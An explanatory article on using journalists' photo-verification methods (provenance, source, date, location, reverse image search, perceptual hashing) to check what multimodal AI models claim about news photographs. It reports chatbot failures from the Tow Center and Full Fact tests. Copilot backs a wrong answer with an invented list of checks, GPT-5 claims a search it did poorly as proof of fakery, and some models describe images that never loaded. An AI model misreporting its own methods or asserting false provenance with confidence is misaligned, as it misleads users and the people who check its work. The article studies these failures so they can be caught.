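# Using photo verification methods to check what AI models say about images

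## What photo verifiers ask, and what a model asserts about a picture

Photo verification means finding out where a picture came from and whether the words attached to it are true. Journalists, fact-checkers and open-source investigators (people who work from public material such as maps, satellite images and social media posts) have a settled method for it, which they teach in handbooks and training courses. People now put the same questions to multimodal models (AI models that take images and text and answer in text). The models often answer wrongly. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), only 14 of 280 answers correctly gave all three of a news photograph's place, date and photographer. A model's answer about a picture makes the same kinds of claims as a caption, so the method that catches false captions ought to catch false answers too. Parts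 of the method can run as software.

### Genuine pictures, false captions

An out-of-context image is a genuine picture that someone presents with a false description. Fact-checkers also call such pictures miscaptioned. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of claims from 135,838 fact checks, calls the technique context manipulation and sorts cases by what the claim gets wrong: the date, the location, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances, as when someone passes off a celebration as a riot.

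Forensic tools look for traces of editing or synthesis, such as irregular compression or noise that does not match across the frame. An unaltered photograph has no such traces. A pixel detector also computes its score from the file alone, so the caption does not affect the result. In August 2021, a photograph of a crowded cargo plane circulated as an Indian Air Force evacuation of Kabul. A political commentator also tweeted it as 800 Afghans aboard a US aircraft. Annie Lab (2021), a fact-checking outlet, traced it to the Philippines in 2013. A detector's score could not distinguish either false caption from the true original.

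Looking at the picture can still help. One test item shown to participants in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) was a photograph of Volodymyr Zelensky with Singapore's president, under a caption about a visit by New Zealand's prime minister. Anyone who recognises Zelensky can reject the caption, but they do so by comparing it with knowledge from outside the picture. Altered content doesn't settle much either. Dufour and colleagues were surprised to find that in most context manipulations the false caption was text laid over the image itself, and many pictures used honestly also have text on them.

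Out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023, according to *COVE* (2025), a paper on automatic caption checking. *COVE* takes the figure from *AMMeBa*, whose data collection ended in November of that year. Miscaptioned material is also the largest category in newer counts, though none is directly comparable. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) gathered 66,135 pairings of image posts on X with the Community Notes (crowd-written corrections) that users had proposed for them, from 2021 to January 2026. They classed 60.2% as miscaptioned, 23.3% as edited and 16.3% as AI-generated. They used keywords and a model to assign the labels, and a manual check of a sample agreed with 92% of the "miscaptioned" labels on images. The posts that X users flag are a different population from what fact-checkers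 choose to investigate.

ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 3,876 fact-checked claims from January to May 2026. It lists 603 as old media in a new context, 521 as out-of-context media, and 422 as AI-generated images. The first two labels make up about 47% of the claims whose label names a visual medium, including video. A Gemini model assigned the labels, and the search terms shaped the sample. Jaidka and colleagues also report that out-of-context media is the most common category of visual misinformation in 2026, across 49 fact-checking organisations. ImageWhisperer's sample also comes from 49 organisations, so the two findings are probably the same piece of evidence.

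### The five pillars

The best-known version of the method comes from First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists in verification. Its handbook, *Verifying Online Information* (Urbani, 2019), lists five things to establish about any picture, called the five pillars.

Verifiers first check provenance, which means asking whether the image is the original or whether someone used it before. They usually do this with reverse image search, which takes an image as the query and returns pages containing the same or similar images. Google, Yandex and TinEye all offer it, and TinEye sorts its results by date. Urbani ranks provenance above the other pillars because a verifier who mistakes a copy for the original will probably get the author, date and place wrong as well.

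The source is the person who took or made the image, not whoever shared it. In First Draft's example, an eyewitness in Cairo films something and sends it to a friend in Paris, who posts it, and the eyewitness is the source. Verifiers search for usernames and profile pictures across platforms, look for contact details, and then make a phone call.

A post's timestamp gives only the time of upload. Cameras save the time of capture, and sometimes the coordinates, in the file as Exif data, but almost all social media platforms remove it. Verifiers then use sun-angle calculators and historical weather records to work out when the picture was taken, which is called chronolocation. To work out where it was taken, which is called geolocation, they match details such as shop signs, telephone codes, ridgelines and roofs against satellite and street imagery. A war or a hurricane can suddenly make the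 satellite imagery useless.

Motivation, the reason someone took the picture, gets the handbook's shortest chapter because First Draft considers it nearly impossible to verify. At best, a verifier can ask, and the answer may be untrue. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, publishes a more recent checklist that covers almost the same topics.

Urbani's handbook has a grid with a row for each question and five grades per row, from NO to YES. In the row on whether the picture is the original, the lowest grade applies when a search finds identical copies from before the event. The fourth applies when no other copies are found and nothing is wrong with the shadows and reflections. The fifth is for a picture that came directly from a source the newsroom has spoken to. First Draft coloured an earlier version of the grid like a traffic light, reasoning that one can rarely be fully confident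 about every aspect of an eyewitness photograph.

The grid shows roughly how much of the verification can be automated. In four of the five rows, the top grade depends on a conversation with the source. The exception is the date, which can reach the top grade when Exif records and other checks agree. Software that only reads the web can therefore reach at most the fourth grade for originality, place and motive, and the third for the photographer's identity, where the fourth requires an exchange of messages.

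### One photograph through all five

The cargo-plane picture is the opening example in Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *Image, Tell me your story!*, a paper on automating the five pillars. A Facebook post of 16 August 2021, which Check Your Fact's *Does This Image Show An Indian Air Force Plane Evacuating People* (2021) examined, began "IAF C 17 with 800 people airlifted" and placed the scene at Kabul airport that morning. (The C-17 is a large military transport; both India and the United States fly it.)

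The provenance check showed that the picture could not be of an evacuation in 2021, because it was already online in 2013. A reverse image search in Factly's *2013 evacuation image from typhoon-hit Philippines is passed off as IAF airlifting* found the same photograph on the US Air Force's website. Alt News, another Indian outlet, could not reach the site, so its *Photo from 2013 viral as Modi govt rescues 800 Indians* relied on an archived copy of an Air Force article from 19 December 2013.

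Finding the original also led to the remaining answers. The photograph's official page, the U.S. Air Force's *Planes over water*, credits Staff Sgt. Ramon Brockington as the photographer. It describes more than 670 residents of Tacloban, in the Philippines, aboard a C-17 before their evacuation to Manila. The motive was to document Operation Damayan, the relief effort after Typhoon Haiyan. The date takes slightly more care because the caption is worded as if the typhoon arrived on 17 November 2013. However, the file number begins with 131117, and Alt News found archived photo details that give that day as the date of capture. Nobody had to geolocate the photograph, which would have been difficult because the inside of a cargo hold has no skyline to match against a map.

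The false caption was also plausible, because a US C-17 had just carried hundreds of people out of Kabul. Cockpit audio suggested 800 passengers, though the confirmed figure was 640. Factly thought people might have mistaken that flight for an Indian one. First Draft advises verifiers to ask first whether the event took place at all, and this caption would have done fairly well on that question.

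Tonglet and colleagues built a dataset, 5Pils, from cases like this one. It holds 1,676 images from articles by Factly, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan, along with each article's answers to the five questions. GPT-4 extracted the answers. Three students reviewed a sample of 50 images and, by majority vote, judged 94% to 100% of the extractions correct, depending on the question. The reference answers can still be less precise than the truth. For the plane, 5Pils lists the source as the US Air Force's official website, so a model that named Brockington would lose marks for being more precise. Tonglet and colleagues acknowledge this defect in the scoring.

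The paper also counts how many articles mention each method. Reverse image search appears in 86% of them, geolocation in 1.94% and keyword search in 1.9%. These are keyword counts, so the geolocation figure leaves out a writer who matched a hillside to a map without using the term. Failed searches are probably undercounted too. Dufour and colleagues noticed that fact checks which mention a reverse image search almost always report a successful one, and suspected that authors leave out the failures. Still, at least 68% of the articles give a location and only about 2% mention geolocation, so most of those locations presumably came from the caption of an earlier copy, as Tacloban did.

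### Sorting what a model asserts

A model's reply to "what is this picture?" usually mixes several kinds of claim that need different tests. For the plane photograph, the claims would look like this.

| Kind of claim | Example | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible content | Hundreds of people sit inside a cargo plane | No pillar; comparison with the picture itself |
| Place | Tacloban, Philippines | Location |
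| Date | November 2013 | Date |
| People and event | Typhoon survivors awaiting evacuation | Provenance, backed by date and location |
| Photographer | Ramon Brockington | Source |
| Authenticity | This is a genuine photograph | Provenance, plus any signed record or watermark in the file |
| Claim about method | I ran a reverse image search | No pillar; the log of what the model did |

Separating visible content from the rest matters because the rest is more often false. In *XNote*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label what was misleading in 1,088 out-of-context posts on X. The event was wrong in 69.0% of them, the time in 56.9%, the people or groups in 56.6% and the location in 41.2%. Objects were wrong in 12.1% and actions in 12.0%. Two researchers audited 100 items and found the labelling accurate (98% and 97%). These are human deceptions, so the percentages do not carry over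 to models, but the reason behind them does. Anyone can check an object against the picture, while a date needs evidence from somewhere else, so a model's perfect description of the cargo hold is no reason to believe the date it gives.

The event has no pillar of its own. Tonglet and colleagues find that most pictures exist to report on an event, so the event tends to be named under motivation.

Authenticity claims can be false. RNZ (2025) reported that Gemini and Copilot called an AI-generated protest picture genuine. Such claims can also be true but useless. "This is a real photograph" is correct about the picture of the plane, but it misleads a user who wanted to know about Kabul.

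A claim about method is about what the model did. The place and date can both be right even if the model never ran the search that supposedly produced them, and nobody could tell this from the picture.

The table will not cover every case. About 40% of the context manipulations that Dufour and colleagues examined fitted none of their subtypes, partly because the researchers had defined those subtypes narrowly.

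### Why confirming can be easier than answering

A scalable check is a test that software can apply to a model's answer without a person judging each case. Checking ten thousand answers then takes more computing but no more fact-checkers. For example, a program might extract "Tacloban, November 2013" from an answer, run an image search, and compare that place and date with the dated pages where the picture appears.

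This is plausible because a specific claim gives the checker a place to look. Someone with only a photograph of a hillside might have to consider the whole planet, but someone who also has coordinates can compare the ridgeline with one satellite view. Tonglet and colleagues use a photograph of a military convoy in dry, mountainous country to show what verifiers do when image search returns nothing. The landscape suggested the Horn of Africa, and the main recent war there was in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. They searched for "soldiers convoy war ethiopia tigray truck", and the tenth result was the same picture on Getty Images with a full caption. Making the guess required knowledge of the region, but testing it took only one query and a look down the results. A model's answer can serve as the guess, even if it is poorly grounded.

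Refuting a date can be cheaper still, since a single reliably dated earlier copy is enough.

The advantage shrinks as the claim gets vaguer. "Somewhere in Southeast Asia, probably after a disaster" gives a program very little to look up. Once a false caption has spread, many pages carry it, so software that merely counts agreeing pages could accept Kabul. The system that Tonglet and colleagues built does not assess how reliable its retrieved pages are. Human verifiers can also confirm the wrong thing, and First Draft warns them against growing attached to one hypothesis because they may then miss the evidence against it. GIJN points out that a photograph that has only ever circulated in a WhatsApp group will produce no match. In that case, the program should abstain by answering that the evidence does not settle the matter.

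## Errors multimodal models make about news photographs

Many people already use chatbots to check claims. From February to September 2025, users made about 1.56 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check a claim, according to a count cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), a paper on how social media users ask for corrections. Grok is the chatbot built into X, where users tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true. Perplexity is an AI search engine. The count covers posts of every kind, not only photographs.

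### The Tow Center test

The 280 answers about news photographs came from a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in August 2025. The researchers picked ten photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies, all of news events that often attract misinformation. They showed the photographs to seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and the newer GPT-5). They asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and what its source was. An answer passed only if the place, date and photographer were all correct. A fact-checker could have found all three fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

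GPT-5 passed just over a quarter of the time. If the 280 queries were split evenly, each chatbot had 40, so GPT-5 would account for about 11 of the 14 passes. The other six chatbots would have about three passes in total, or roughly one in every 80 queries.

The pass mark was strict, and some of the failing answers were partly right. The chatbots got the place right more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. Most of them also read the out-of-focus signs in a picture of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot. However, published agency photographs are among the easiest images to verify. A bystander's phone picture with no earlier copies online would be harder to trace, and ten pictures are too few to predict how the chatbots would do on other kinds.

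The results on authenticity are worse than they look at first. All ten photographs were genuine, so a program that answered "real" every time would have had a perfect score on that question. Every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a chatbot called the downloaded file AI-generated and a screenshot of the same picture real, or the other way round. At least one answer in each such pair must be wrong, and software could look for these contradictions by asking twice with slightly different copies. (Two matching answers would prove little, since both could be wrong.)

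Dedicated AI-image detectors also mistake authentic photographs for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested five leading detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war. The detectors labeled the photographs AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and the worst detector did so for 40% of them.

How confident an answer sounded was also a poor guide to whether it was right. Chatbots in the Tow Center test often hedged correct answers with "likely" or "appears to be", and gave some wrong ones with complete confidence. Copilot backed a wrong answer with an invented list of checks. Turning on the "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" modes, which let a chatbot search and reason for longer, produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. Without those modes, the chatbots declined to answer more often, which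 can be better for someone verifying a photo because a wrong date does more damage than a missing one.

### How the answers went wrong

A reverse image search engine turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and looks for files with similar fingerprints. The chatbots mostly wrote a description of the picture instead, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went. GPT-5 occasionally seemed to run a real image search and return pages that contained the picture, and Columbia Journalism Review partly attributes GPT-5's better score to this.

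Searching by description can work, but Perplexity got only one of the ten photographs right. Alberto Saiz took that photograph, of people walking through a flooded street in Valencia, for the Associated Press (AP) on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's answer started from a number plate in the Spanish format, stucco walls typical of southern Europe, and the muddy brown water characteristic of that flood. Further searches led it to the right date and Saiz's name.

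Grok's research mode picked up many of the same clues, plus the words "Venice Beach" on somebody's shirt. It narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, then settled on floods in Venice, Italy, because the other clues suggested Europe. It gave far too much weight to the shirt, which was weak evidence because people wear shirts with the names of places they have never visited. The picture also showed a pile of cars, which should have counted against the answer because the historic centre of Venice has no car traffic. A checker could catch this sort of error by asking whether each clue fits the proposed place.

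When a model gets the place wrong, it usually gets later steps wrong too. For example, searching for photographers who covered floods in Venice will not lead to Saiz. The Tow Center researchers found that a chatbot that missed the location often missed the date and photographer as well. An automatic check should therefore test the place before anything that depends on it. If the place fails that check, the date and photographer need separate evidence, even if nothing directly contradicts them.

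Sergey Ponomarev photographed a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, after the earthquake of September 2023. The research mode of o4-mini-high misread no clue in the picture, but still attributed it to the shelling of Ukrainian cities in the first weeks of Russia's invasion. A real AP photograph from Kharkiv shows a similar scene, and "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both pictures accurately but omits everything that distinguishes one kitchen from the other. Comparing the two image files directly would have immediately shown that they were different photographs.

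Grok's errors about photographs from Gaza in the summer of 2025 may have had a similar cause. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined two of them. AP's Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a girl begging for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, but Grok said she was a Yazidi girl photographed near Sinjar, Iraq, on 10 August 2014. Grok also said that pictures of a malnourished two-year-old and his mother in Gaza's Shati refugee camp were from Yemen in 2016. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, reported a third case, in which Grok placed a picture of a girl by AFP's Omar al-Qattaa in Yemen. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok under fire for Gaza child image error*, Grok identified her as seven-year-old Amal Hussain, photographed in October 2018. The girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, photographed on 2 August 2025. The answers alone do not show whether Grok matched a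 description to an older scene or reproduced a caption from its training data.

In all three cases, a false answer made people doubt a true caption. Users on X repeated Grok's dates as proof that the pictures were old, and critics accused a French member of parliament, Aymeric Caron, of spreading disinformation for posting al-Qattaa's photograph. DW settled the case of the girl in Gaza City with a reverse image search, which led to AP. AP also had a second picture of her from another angle, which is hard to reconcile with a fabricated "Iraq 2014" caption.

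#### A familiar face instead of the one in the picture

The Tow Center's set included an AP photograph of Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2025. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican but mistook Leo for a predecessor, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, which led them to give the wrong date and photographer. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that the web has far more pictures of earlier popes. A simpler explanation may be that Leo had become pope that same month, so a model with older training data would have had no pictures of him as pope.

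A later experiment gives some support to the idea that a model's memory of a picture can override the one it is shown. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 multimodal models on 1,507 edits of well-known images, such as historical photographs and film stills. One set of 132 edits replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one and left the rest of the scene unchanged. When asked who was in the picture, Kimi-K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, named the original person in 62.1% of its answers.

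Kimi-K3 sometimes called an edited photograph authentic even though it could tell the new face from the original. When the researchers showed it the face region by itself, it could distinguish the two in 55 of 119 cases, but it still called the full edited photograph authentic in 35 of those 55.

Bao and colleagues also tested pictures edited to add a person away from the main figure. Giving the models the true event and date alongside the full picture did not help them identify what was wrong. When the researchers cropped out the familiar composition and kept the same caption, all 21 models in the comparison identified the inserted person or the factual conflict more often. The comparison included only models that usually recognised the full scenes and could already spot at least a tenth of the edits. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on genuine and forged pictures, rose by 7.6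 points for GPT-5.6 but by only 0.2 for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

The experiment suggests that software can check a model's answer by cropping the face or the disputed detail, asking about it separately, and comparing that answer with the one for the whole picture. It does not directly explain the error about the Pope Leo photograph, because that photograph was unedited.

#### A failed search as proof of fakery

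GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, although the photograph had appeared in the press. Its stated reason was that "a thorough reverse search did not find this exact image" at reputable outlets or agencies, and it added that the press would probably have shown such a striking scene. Other chatbots in the test also falsely claimed that a photograph had never been published before.

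GPT-5's reasoning would be poor even if the search had been thorough. It treated the absence of earlier copies as evidence of fabrication, but under First Draft's grid this counts slightly in a picture's favour. Absence can be useful evidence when a picture supposedly comes from a particular agency and is missing from that agency's complete archive. A web search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence because search engines miss pages, so the model should abstain from a verdict.

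### Full Fact's trial on fresh rumours

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on material that was still spreading, whereas the Tow Center's photographs had been online for weeks or months. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to the models just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through the companies' APIs, which let developers connect their own programs to a model.

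In five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Its published list has 33 from before publication and six from after, and one entry can cover several models. Of the 33, six concern written claims or documents and 27 concern pictures or video. Those 27 break down roughly like this:

| What the models got wrong | Entries |
|---|---|
| Called a fabricated or edited picture or video real | 14 |
| Gave genuine material the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
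| Took a video game or a television drama for real war footage | 2 |
| Called genuine footage AI-generated | 1 |

In some of the ten errors about genuine material, the model seems to have accepted a false caption. Grok said a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv and resulted from an Iranian missile attack. Grok and two Gemini models mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a fire in Belfast. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT, mistook a September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march for a May 2026 march of the same name. A single copy dated 2025 would expose this error.

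In other cases a model supplied a false account of its own. Grok misidentified a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia as an exodus from Crimea, and Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified it as the 2023 Burning Man festival in Nevada. For a picture of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT gave a street in Tel Aviv, an Israeli broadcaster and the date 26 October 2024, which were all wrong but specific enough to check.

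Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors do not give an error rate and can't be compared with the Tow Center's 14 in 280. The list can't properly rank the models either, although Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. *Fact-check?* does give a denominator, and Grok does better there. Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That comparison covers posts in general, on which professionals can reasonably differ. The location of a photograph is usually less open to interpretation.

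#### After the fact checks appeared

Many answers improved after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had labelled a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real now gave the right answer, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. Grok dropped its false claim about a picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire and cited Full Fact's article. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still labelled an AI-generated view of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

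The models probably made these corrections because they found a published verdict, not because they had become better at examining pictures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a case in which Grok began citing a Community Note within about a minute of its appearance under a video that supposedly showed strikes on an airport in Tel Aviv. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, yet still called the footage real in some answers.

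Chatbots also do better on questions about written claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. A good record on known falsehoods is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a new photograph.

#### What the companies replied

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its API and not the ChatGPT that consumers use. It also said that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that gets only a link may never receive the picture. That could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. If so, the models did not misread the image, but they were still wrong to describe it instead of reporting that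 it had not loaded.

Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but 3.1 Pro was not. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could presumably find the fact checks online. The retest is therefore weak evidence of what Gemini would have told a user on the first day. X did not respond.

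### An altered photograph of a real event

On 24 September 2026, Donald Trump hosted a state dinner at the White House for Xi Jinping. By the next morning, a picture was circulating in which Elon Musk, one of the guests, balanced silverware on his finger during a toast. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked Grok about the picture several times. Grok said it was sure the picture was real, and that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event".

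Most of the picture's details were accurate, including the place, date and event, because it was an altered copy of a genuine photograph by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images. Checking those details would only have made the picture more believable. The way to expose the alteration was to compare the picture with Dietsch's original, which was already online.

Cruder fakes of the same dinner can be identified from their context. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined one that showed Jeff Bezos at the head table. Getty's photographs showed a much smaller table with a red tablecloth instead of a white one, no Bezos, and both first ladies in different dresses. The fake also had a visible label from Grok's image generator.

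Other chatbots did better than Grok on the silverware picture. ChatGPT and Gemini both called it fake, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that appeared warped and fused. That clue was useful here, but a cleaner edit would not leave it. Copilot cautiously answered that there was not enough evidence to say either way, but an image search could have found the original. Some tests would not allow that answer. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real and AI-made images, tells models to choose "real" or "fake" even when the evidence is inconclusive.

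A model can also recognise that an image is fake but misjudge how much of it is. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, gave Gemini a picture of Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace that had been generated entirely with Google's own tools. Gemini answered that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men. A watermark check would be the natural way to find out that the whole picture was generated. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a case in which Google's AI Mode called a fabricated picture of Elizaldy Co, a fugitive Philippine politician, authentic. AFP's fact-checkers tracked down the web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator.

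### What newer models change

Newer models have replaced those in the Tow Center and Full Fact tests. A search in December 2026 found no tests of GPT-6.2, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or Grok 4.8 on news photographs. Novak's trials are recent, but he does not give the model versions, and each trial covers a single picture.

*Mandela-Bench* comes closest to testing GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash on genuine news photographs. It includes 474 untouched originals, and when asked only whether a picture was authentic, the two models called about 95% of these real, far better than o4-mini-high's six mistakes on ten photographs. However, famous images are likely to be in the training data, unlike a news photograph from this week. The same models were much weaker on the forgeries: GPT-5.6 detected 40.9% of them and Gemini-3.8-Flash 66.3%. Asking them to check the people, objects and period against their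 background knowledge raised those figures to 61.0% and 80.5%, but also caused more false alarms on genuine pictures.

In one of the paper's control experiments, the researchers gave authentic images captions about a different event from the same era. GPT-5.6 called 83.9% of these images fake, and Gemini-3.8-Flash 80.6%. The models were partly right, since the captions did not fit, but a user who reads "fake" will throw out a genuine photograph along with its bad caption. Software that checks such answers needs to request separate verdicts on the picture and the caption.

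## Finding earlier copies with reverse image search

In December 2016, as Syrian government forces advanced into eastern Aleppo, people on Twitter widely shared a picture of a woman mourning dead children as a scene from the fighting. A reverse image search finds a copy posted online in 2014. Amnesty International's investigators use the case to teach the technique in Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2020). The 2014 copy refutes the caption even if the woman is never identified. It would also refute a model's claim that the picture shows the 2016 fighting, and software can search for such copies automatically.

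### The routine by hand

Verifiers usually run a picture through several engines because each one covers a different part of the web. Citizen Evidence Lab suggests Yandex for faces, landscapes and objects, and Baidu for Chinese landmarks and pictures likely to appear in Chinese news outlets. TinEye looks only for copies of the same image, so it often finds nothing. According to IWPR's *Using Reverse Image Search*, a lesson for journalists, Yandex's results may come mostly from Russia and eastern Europe even when the photograph does not. The browser extension described in Bellingcat's *Search by Image* saves some work by letting verifiers send a picture to Google Lens, Bing, Yandex and TinEye from the right-click menu.

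Much of the advice about which engine is best goes back to a 2019 comparison by Aric Toler of Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, which put Yandex clearly ahead. Jhaveri (2026), in *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine*, considers much of Toler's guide still relevant. The security company DomainTools also rates Yandex strongest for faces and locations, in a later but informal comparison. Nobody seems to have tested the current engines on the same set of news photographs, so anyone building a checker should try them on the kind of picture it will handle.

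If searching with the whole picture finds nothing useful, a verifier crops it. Cropping can remove an added border or text, or isolate one building, sign or vehicle for the engine to match. Verifiers also try a mirrored version, since people who reuse a picture sometimes flip it. A crop of a building may lead to other photographs of that building, which can help identify the place but don't show when this picture first appeared.

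Next, verifiers look for the oldest copy. TinEye can sort results by the date it indexed each image, which may be long after publication. Because the picture must have been online by then, the date can refute a caption that claims a later event, though it is poor evidence of when the photo was taken. TinEye can also sort by how much each copy has changed, which GIJN used to find versions of an altered billboard photograph from Liberia. Google's *Get helpful context with About this image* describes a panel that lists where a picture may have first appeared and where else it has been online.

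Verifiers then read the oldest page for its caption, credit and date, but later pages sometimes have better answers. Tonglet and colleagues ranked the pages their search found by publication date, and again by how well each page's text fitted the picture. They then scored each ranking by how near the top it put the most useful pages. Ranking by fit scored higher for the location (61.4 against 55.8 out of 100) and the motivation (71.9 against 64.2), with almost no difference for the date. An old page may be just a photo gallery, while a later article names the town. A checker should therefore use the oldest copy to test the date and read the others for details such as location and motivation.

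### How an engine recognises a copy

Reverse image search software compares short fingerprints of pictures. Comparing a picture with billions of others pixel by pixel would take too long, and it would miss screenshots and smaller versions because their pixels are different.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of a picture, made of bits. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It then compares each square with its neighbour to the right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Saving the picture again at lower quality rarely changes which of two squares is brighter, so the hash stays almost the same. A cryptographic hash, the kind security software uses, would change completely, so it can find only identical files.

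To compare two perceptual hashes, the software counts the positions where they differ. For example, 10110100 and 10010110 differ in the third and seventh positions, so the distance between them is 2. The developer sets a tolerance, say 10 bits out of 64, and treats anything within it as a match.

A generous tolerance has a price, because unrelated pictures sometimes agree by chance. Suppose that hashes were completely random. There are $\binom{64}{k}$ ways for two hashes to differ in exactly $k$ positions, so the chance that they differ in at most 10 is

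$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{64}{k}\approx\frac{1.84\times10^{11}}{1.84\times10^{19}}\approx 10^{-8}.$$

Searching an index of 10 billion images means making 10 billion comparisons, so a one in 100 million chance of a false match per comparison would give about 100 false matches per search. Lowering the tolerance to 5 bits would reduce this to about one false match in every 220 searches, but would miss more copies that someone had cropped or written over.

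Many photographs have a bright sky above dark ground, so their hashes resemble one another and false matches would be more common than if hashes were random. Software can deal with this by using the hash only to pick candidates, then lining up each candidate with the query image and comparing the details.

This hashing method is also why verifiers search with cropped and flipped versions of a picture. Cropping shifts everything in the grid, and mirroring reverses every comparison, so either can push a true copy far outside the tolerance. A program can handle mirroring with little extra computation by also hashing a flipped version of the query. Cropping is harder to handle because there are so many possible crops.

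An embedding copes better with such changes. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a picture. Training makes the lists for related pictures point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If each picture's list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

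Whether two images count as "related" depends on how the network was trained. SSCD was trained to detect copies, and *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes using it to remove duplicates from a collection of about 33 million images. CLIP computes embeddings for both texts and pictures, and gives high scores to those with similar subjects. Tonglet and colleagues used it to judge how well a page's text fitted a picture. CLIP could easily give a high score to the two wrecked kitchens in Morocco and Kharkiv that o4-mini-high seems to have confused, while a copy detector should give them a low one. Only a true copy can show where a photograph came from, so software that uses Google Lens, which returns similar pictures as well as copies, has to tell the two apart.

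The same matching works on smaller collections. The browser tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) compares the images on a page with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have debunked, and warns the user of any match. Jhaveri explains how to index a private collection, and has used the method to identify soldiers fighting in Ukraine from images on Russian social media sites.

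### Searching with the picture or with words

Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test searched with a description of the picture instead of the picture itself. Some newer systems have a separate tool for each method. In *Neos* (2026), a model alternates between searching and reasoning about images. It has one tool that takes up to five text queries and another that takes up to three images. Neither tool shows the model the candidate pictures, so the model has to fetch one before comparing it with the original. A developer can read the log to see whether the model searched with the picture and whether it looked at the match.

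In *XFACTA*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of searching on 240 posts from X, half of them genuine. GPT-4o judged each post real or fake using one kind of evidence at a time. The table gives the share it judged correctly with evidence from Google.

| Evidence | All posts | Out-of-context posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Text found by searching for the caption | 87.1% | 77.1% |
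| Images found by searching for the caption | 81.7% | 85.4% |
| Text found by searching with the image | 77.9% | 83.3% |
| Text found with queries the model wrote | 77.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4o's 93.8% without evidence overstates how well it did, because it also labeled about half of the genuine posts fake.

The 60.4% figure is more informative. GPT-4o mostly wrote search queries that paraphrased the caption. If the caption describes a real event and only the picture is wrong, these searches find plenty of support for the caption, and the model then approves the post. Its confidence in these cases averaged 88.7 out of 100.

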